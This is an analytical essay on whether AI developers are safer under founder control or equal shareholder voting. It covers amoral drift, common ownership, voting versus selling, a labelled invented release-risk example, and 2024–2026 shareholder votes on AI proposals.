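A seven-year limit may also take effect too late to address dangerous conduct. If SpaceX had adopted one when it listed, Musk would have kept his extra votes until June 2033. In most dual-class companies studied by Aran and colleagues, the chief executive had left well before a time limit took effect, so the limit could hardly have made a difference. One theoretical study of dual-class listings suggests reducing the extra votes when a company performs badly for a long time, but this would leave a reckless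 founder in control if the company was profitable.

### Harm to people outside the company

Nearly all of this research measures outcomes for investors. Tobin's *q* rises when a company becomes more valuable, even if it does so by endangering the public. Patents measure invention but not whether the inventions are safe.

Suppose releasing a model would add $10 billion to a company's value but cause $50 billion of expected harm to other people, and the courts would make the company pay only $4 billion of that. Its shareholders would gain $6 billion. A founder with a 5% economic stake would gain $300 million and one with 50% would gain $3 billion, so a larger stake would give the founder a stronger financial reason to release the model. Equal voting rights would not stop the release if the other shareholders cared only about money. In this case the founder's personal values could matter more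 than the voting structure, and could make the founder more or less careful than investors.

Adams and Ferreira list how founders' power affects people outside the company as a question for future research. Researchers could study it by comparing accidents, safety violations or pollution at similar companies with different voting structures. They would still struggle to estimate the risk of a rare disaster, because a company can take that risk for years while its profits rise and no harm is recorded.

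## Whether shareholders would restrain an executive who endangers others

One vote per share lets investors replace a reckless chief executive, but they may not want to if the recklessness is profitable. Some economists and lawyers expect shareholders to take the profit, since most of the harm falls on other people. Others expect shareholders to object, either because they also own the companies that would suffer or because they care about more than money. Votes on AI proposals test these predictions only loosely, since most were requests for reports on milder risks than a dangerous release.

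### Profit for shareholders, harm for others

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it cannot pay for most of the damage, and its shareholders lose only their shares. Shareholders can therefore benefit from taking a risk like this even when it is a terrible bet for everyone else.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that a company can do harm even if most of its shareholders would vote against it. In their example, a company can make $100 harmlessly, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. The harmless option is better for society, because $150 minus $60 is only $90. A bidder who cares only about money then offers $120 for the whole company and announces that anyone who holds out will later get the equivalent of $110.

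Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will almost certainly not change the result. If the bid succeeds, selling pays better than holding out. If it fails, the shareholder has sold for $120 and can buy back at $100. Everyone therefore sells, and the bidder switches to the harmful option and makes $30. A well-meaning bidder cannot profit from doing the reverse, because it would have to pay $150 for a company that is worth $100 once it stops doing harm. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

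The economists accept that takeovers cause less drift than they once did, because court rulings and poison pills make it hard to buy a US company against the wishes of most shareholders. The other cause they identify, which matters more here, is that many directors believe the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares. The economists think this belief is mistaken.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from ordinary shareholders when they needed more protection from employees and suppliers who also own equity. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". They share ordinary shareholders' interest in profit but have much more power to get their way, because researchers can leave and suppliers can withhold computing power, while ordinary shareholders can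 vote, sue or sell. The price at which OpenAI's employees could sell their shares implied that the company was worth $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in early 2024, which gave both staff and investors a reason to want Altman back.

The chapter acknowledges that its claims about motives are speculative. It suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, but warns that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers might appear long after the shares have vested. It concludes that the public should not leave serious AI risks to companies' private arrangements.

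This explains the revolt at OpenAI well, but employees do not always push for profit. Google's staff, for example, protested against military work. The chapter also describes private companies. Once a company goes public, employees can sell their shares more easily, and public investors may gain a say in who runs it.

### Investors who own part of everything

An index fund holds shares in nearly every large listed company. Condon argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) that such investors should rationally count the damage one of their companies does to the others. This would explain why large investors pressed oil producers to cut emissions, since climate change threatens the rest of their holdings. If criminals used an AI model to shut down banks and hospitals, an index fund could likewise lose more on its other shares than it had gained on the developer's.

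The argument holds only if the damage falls on companies the investor owns and outweighs the developer's profit. Harm to people who own no shares matters only through its effect on business. Common owners may also want a risky model released sooner if it would make their other companies more profitable.

Someone must also act on these interests. Fund managers usually vote on behalf of the savers whose money they invest, and earn only a small fee on that money. If a manager charges 0.05% a year, a $350 million loss to a fund costs the manager $175,000 in annual fees, which would not pay for much of a campaign.

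Common ownership could also make AI products more expensive, though safer, because an investor who owns shares in all the competitors in an industry may prefer that they compete less.

### Voting compared with selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, consider investors who care about other people directly. In their model, a company can prevent harm worth *h* by spending *d*. An investor who owns a fraction *a* of the company bears *ad* of the cost, and gives other people's gains and losses a weight *λ* between 0 and 1. The investor votes to prevent the harm if

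*λ*(*h* − (1 − *a*)*d*) > *ad*

If *a* is tiny, the investor's own cost is close to zero. Any investor with a *λ* above zero then votes to prevent the harm whenever the harm is larger than the cost of preventing it.

The paper illustrates this with DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm. An owner of 20% of the company would have paid $3.8 million, and would have voted to burn it only if *λ* was above about 1%. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US market would have paid 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and the economists have no evidence that the family with the 20% stake took part in DuPont's decision.

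In the model, selling shares works less well than voting unless most investors are purely selfish. When ethical investors sell, others buy the shares at a slightly lower price, which may not be low enough to change what the company does. The paper cites a study that found no effect on South African share prices when investors sold in protest at apartheid. But selling can attract publicity.

Voting gives the best result only if most investors care at least slightly about harm to others, each owns a small part of the company, and the vote binds the company. Investors must also know the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it. AI companies meet few of these conditions. Most shareholder proposals are not binding, nobody can measure the risk of a new model precisely, and fund managers who vote on savers' behalf may think they must consider only savers' financial interests. The paper also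 accepts that voting cannot work at companies like Meta.

The result depends heavily on how responsible investors feel for the harm a company does. Hart and Zingales's 2017 paper assumes that an investor who owns a millionth of a company counts only a millionth of that harm. In its $150 example, that investor would need a *λ* above 5/6 to choose the harmless option. The 2022 paper drops the assumption, so almost any concern for others is enough. People probably vary between these extremes, and the model cannot show where most of them are.

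### An invented example of a dangerous release

The figures in this example are invented. A developer can release a model that would add $20 billion to its value but has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The developer would bear $200 billion of that loss, other listed companies $2.5 trillion, and individuals and governments the remaining $2.3 trillion. The table multiplies each loss by 1% and compares a founder who owns 10% of the developer and nothing else with a fund that owns 5% of every listed company.

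| Expected effect of the release | Everyone | Founder | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain | +$20 billion | +$2 billion | +$1 billion |
| Developer's losses | −$2 billion | −$0.2 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Other listed companies' losses | −$25 billion | None | −$1.25 billion |
| Losses to individuals and governments | −$23 billion | None | None |
| Total | −$30 billion | +$1.8 billion | −$0.35 billion |

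If both consider only money, the founder votes for the release and the fund votes against it. The founder would oppose the release only if the chance of disaster were above 10%, because the developer's own expected losses would then exceed $20 billion. The fund would oppose it above about 0.74%, and someone who counted every loss would oppose it above 0.4%. Few people could estimate such a risk precisely enough to know whether it was above 0.74%, so a fund that wanted to support the release could probably find an expert who thought the risk was low enough.

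The fund's vote also depends on the other figures. If the fund owned 7% of the developer but still 5% of everything else, it would gain slightly from the release. If the model added $10 billion to the value of the companies that used it, the fund with its original holdings would gain $150 million and vote in favour, even though society as a whole would still lose $20 billion.

Ethical concern could then matter more than money. A saver who owned a hundred-millionth of every listed company would gain $30 from the release, and might gladly give that up to prevent an expected loss of $20 billion. The founder would have to give up $1.8 billion to spare other people a net loss of $21.8 billion. A founder willing to give up more than about eight cents to spare others a dollar of loss would do so. A conscientious founder could therefore be more careful than a fund that considers only its financial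 return.

### Votes on AI risks

Shareholder proposals on AI have won less support since 2024. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Some of the best results were at Apple and Netflix in 2024, where requests for reports on the use of AI won about 37% and 43%.

The table shows results at three companies, using figures from Glass Lewis and from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign document for the Microsoft proposal.

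| Company | Subject of the proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% | Vote due on 8 December |
| Amazon | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | – | 7.4% |
| Alphabet | Risks from improper use of data in AI | 12.4% | 12.3% |
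| Alphabet | Making the audit committee responsible for AI | – | 3.7% |
| Amazon | A council to represent workers' views on AI | – | 0.001% |

Alphabet's figures understate independent shareholders' support because the founders have most of the votes. Support for the proposal for equal voting rights was about three times as high without the insiders' votes. If insiders also opposed the AI proposals and turnout was similar, independent support was about 38% for the proposal on data, 23% for the one on climate targets and 11% for the one on the audit committee. A majority of independent shareholders would still have opposed all three.

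Investors seem much more interested in having power than in using it on other people's behalf. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that governance proposals at technology companies averaged 37% support in 2026, while environmental and social ones averaged 13%. Palantir is an exception. Investor Advocates for Social Justice report that 56% of its investors other than insiders supported an assessment of the company's effect on human rights.

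These votes do not prove that investors are indifferent to danger, since a shareholder may care about AI risks and still think another report would achieve little. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. None of the proposals in the table was to stop a release or remove an executive. The results are better evidence against Broccardo and colleagues' hope that small investors will vote for the public good whenever it costs them almost nothing, because a report costs shareholders very little.

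### How the largest fund managers vote

The voting records of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street suggest that they are less willing to restrain a company that endangers other companies than Condon's theory predicts. Each manages funds that own part of nearly every large American company, so on this theory they should be among the shareholders most willing to do so. In the 2024 season BlackRock supported about 4% of environmental and social proposals, and Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States.

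The three managers together usually hold between a sixth and a fifth of a large company's shares and cast a larger fraction of the votes. Even Amazon's 18.4% in 2026 was therefore probably too low for all three to have voted all their shares in favour. Microsoft's 26% could have included all three, but the total does not show who voted for the proposal.

The managers may have thought that the proposals were badly written or that companies already disclosed enough. They also face political and legal risks. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the three managers, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to make coal companies cut production. The managers denied it. The alleged conduct is close to what Condon's theory predicts of common owners, so the lawsuit gives the managers a reason to avoid putting similar pressure on AI developers.

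Some fund managers now let savers choose among several voting policies. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could attract ethical investors by promising to vote as they would. Both options would have more effect if many savers used them.

### Changes to the rules on proposals and advice

In February 2025 SEC staff made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals on social questions. They also warned that large passive investors could lose the right to file simpler ownership reports if they pressured managers, for instance by making their votes for directors conditional on a policy change. For the 2026 proxy season the staff mostly stopped ruling on whether companies could exclude proposals and left the decision to the companies.

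Shareholders filed 605 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2024 but only 275 in the first half of 2026, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). The number that reached a vote fell from 389 to 162. Thirteen of the 18 AI proposals filed in 2026 reached a vote. Excluding proposals may have become easier for companies without SEC staff review. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals of all kinds, SEC staff agreed on five, and four still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

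Other companies were more cautious, and Ballotpedia cites a Glass Lewis finding that companies were excluding significantly fewer proposals than before. The SEC's September 2026 plan to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals would go much further. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has nevertheless agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through that year.

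Politicians have also targeted proxy advisers. According to Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, a 2025 Texas law requires them to disclose when their advice on a Texas company rests on non-financial factors or contradicts the board's recommendation. A federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it against Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers. Cooley found that proposals opposed by Institutional Shareholder Services averaged between 3% and 17% support, depending on the type of proposal, but warns that the advice may not have caused the low support.

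These changes make it harder for investors to raise concerns about a danger, but they do not explain why AI proposals that reached a vote won so little support. Shareholders have also voted to accept tighter limits. Nearly all proposals to move a company's legal home passed in the first half of 2026, including Exxon Mobil's and Dell's, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). Both companies were moving to Texas, which allows such limits.

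### Who is likely to be more careful

Open MIC, which campaigns for investors to hold technology companies to account, published *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* in May 2026, before SpaceX listed. It argues that a few "founder kings" should not control such a consequential technology without answering to investors or the public. It points to social media companies, where it says founders protected from investors made decisions that harmed the public and led to poor financial results. It urged investors to demand better terms before AI companies listed, as pension funds did at SpaceX, without success.

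The comparison with social media is weak evidence that equal votes would protect the public. Most of Meta's independent shareholders wanted equal votes, but by 2025 most no longer supported a report on child safety. Equal votes might have led Meta to spend less on the metaverse without making its products safer for children. At Nvidia, which has equal votes, investors welcomed Jensen Huang back while an investigation into possible foreign targeting was still under way.

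Open MIC's case is stronger where the danger to the public also threatens the company, because investors would want a change of leadership, while pride or conviction might keep a founder from stepping down. Stricter liability for AI developers would make such cases more common, and so make equal votes more useful to the public.

The opposing argument is that founders or trustees may be more careful than the market. Hart and Zingales point out that a founder who wants a company to avoid harm can keep voting control or appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its trust. Hart and Zingales also warn that protecting a board this way makes incompetent managers hard to remove.

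This argument assumes that the people in control care more about harm than the average investor does, and that they and their successors will continue to. Some founders may care that much, and founders usually know more about their models than outsiders do. But people who start AI companies are probably more optimistic than most about what they are building. In the invented example, a founder who believed the chance of disaster was 0.1% would release the model even if he cared about strangers' losses as much as his own. Trustees without shares have no financial reason to approve a dangerous release, but they also lose no money if they fail to notice one.

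Supporters of shareholder control tend to compare a concerned investor with a reckless founder, while supporters of founder control tend to compare a principled founder with a greedy investor. The votes so far suggest that the typical investor is not especially concerned but could change their mind. Support for AI proposals at the largest companies has fallen by almost two-thirds in two years, and it could rise again after a serious accident. Shareholders could then replace the chief executive if all shares carried equal votes, but at SpaceX they would still need Musk's consent.
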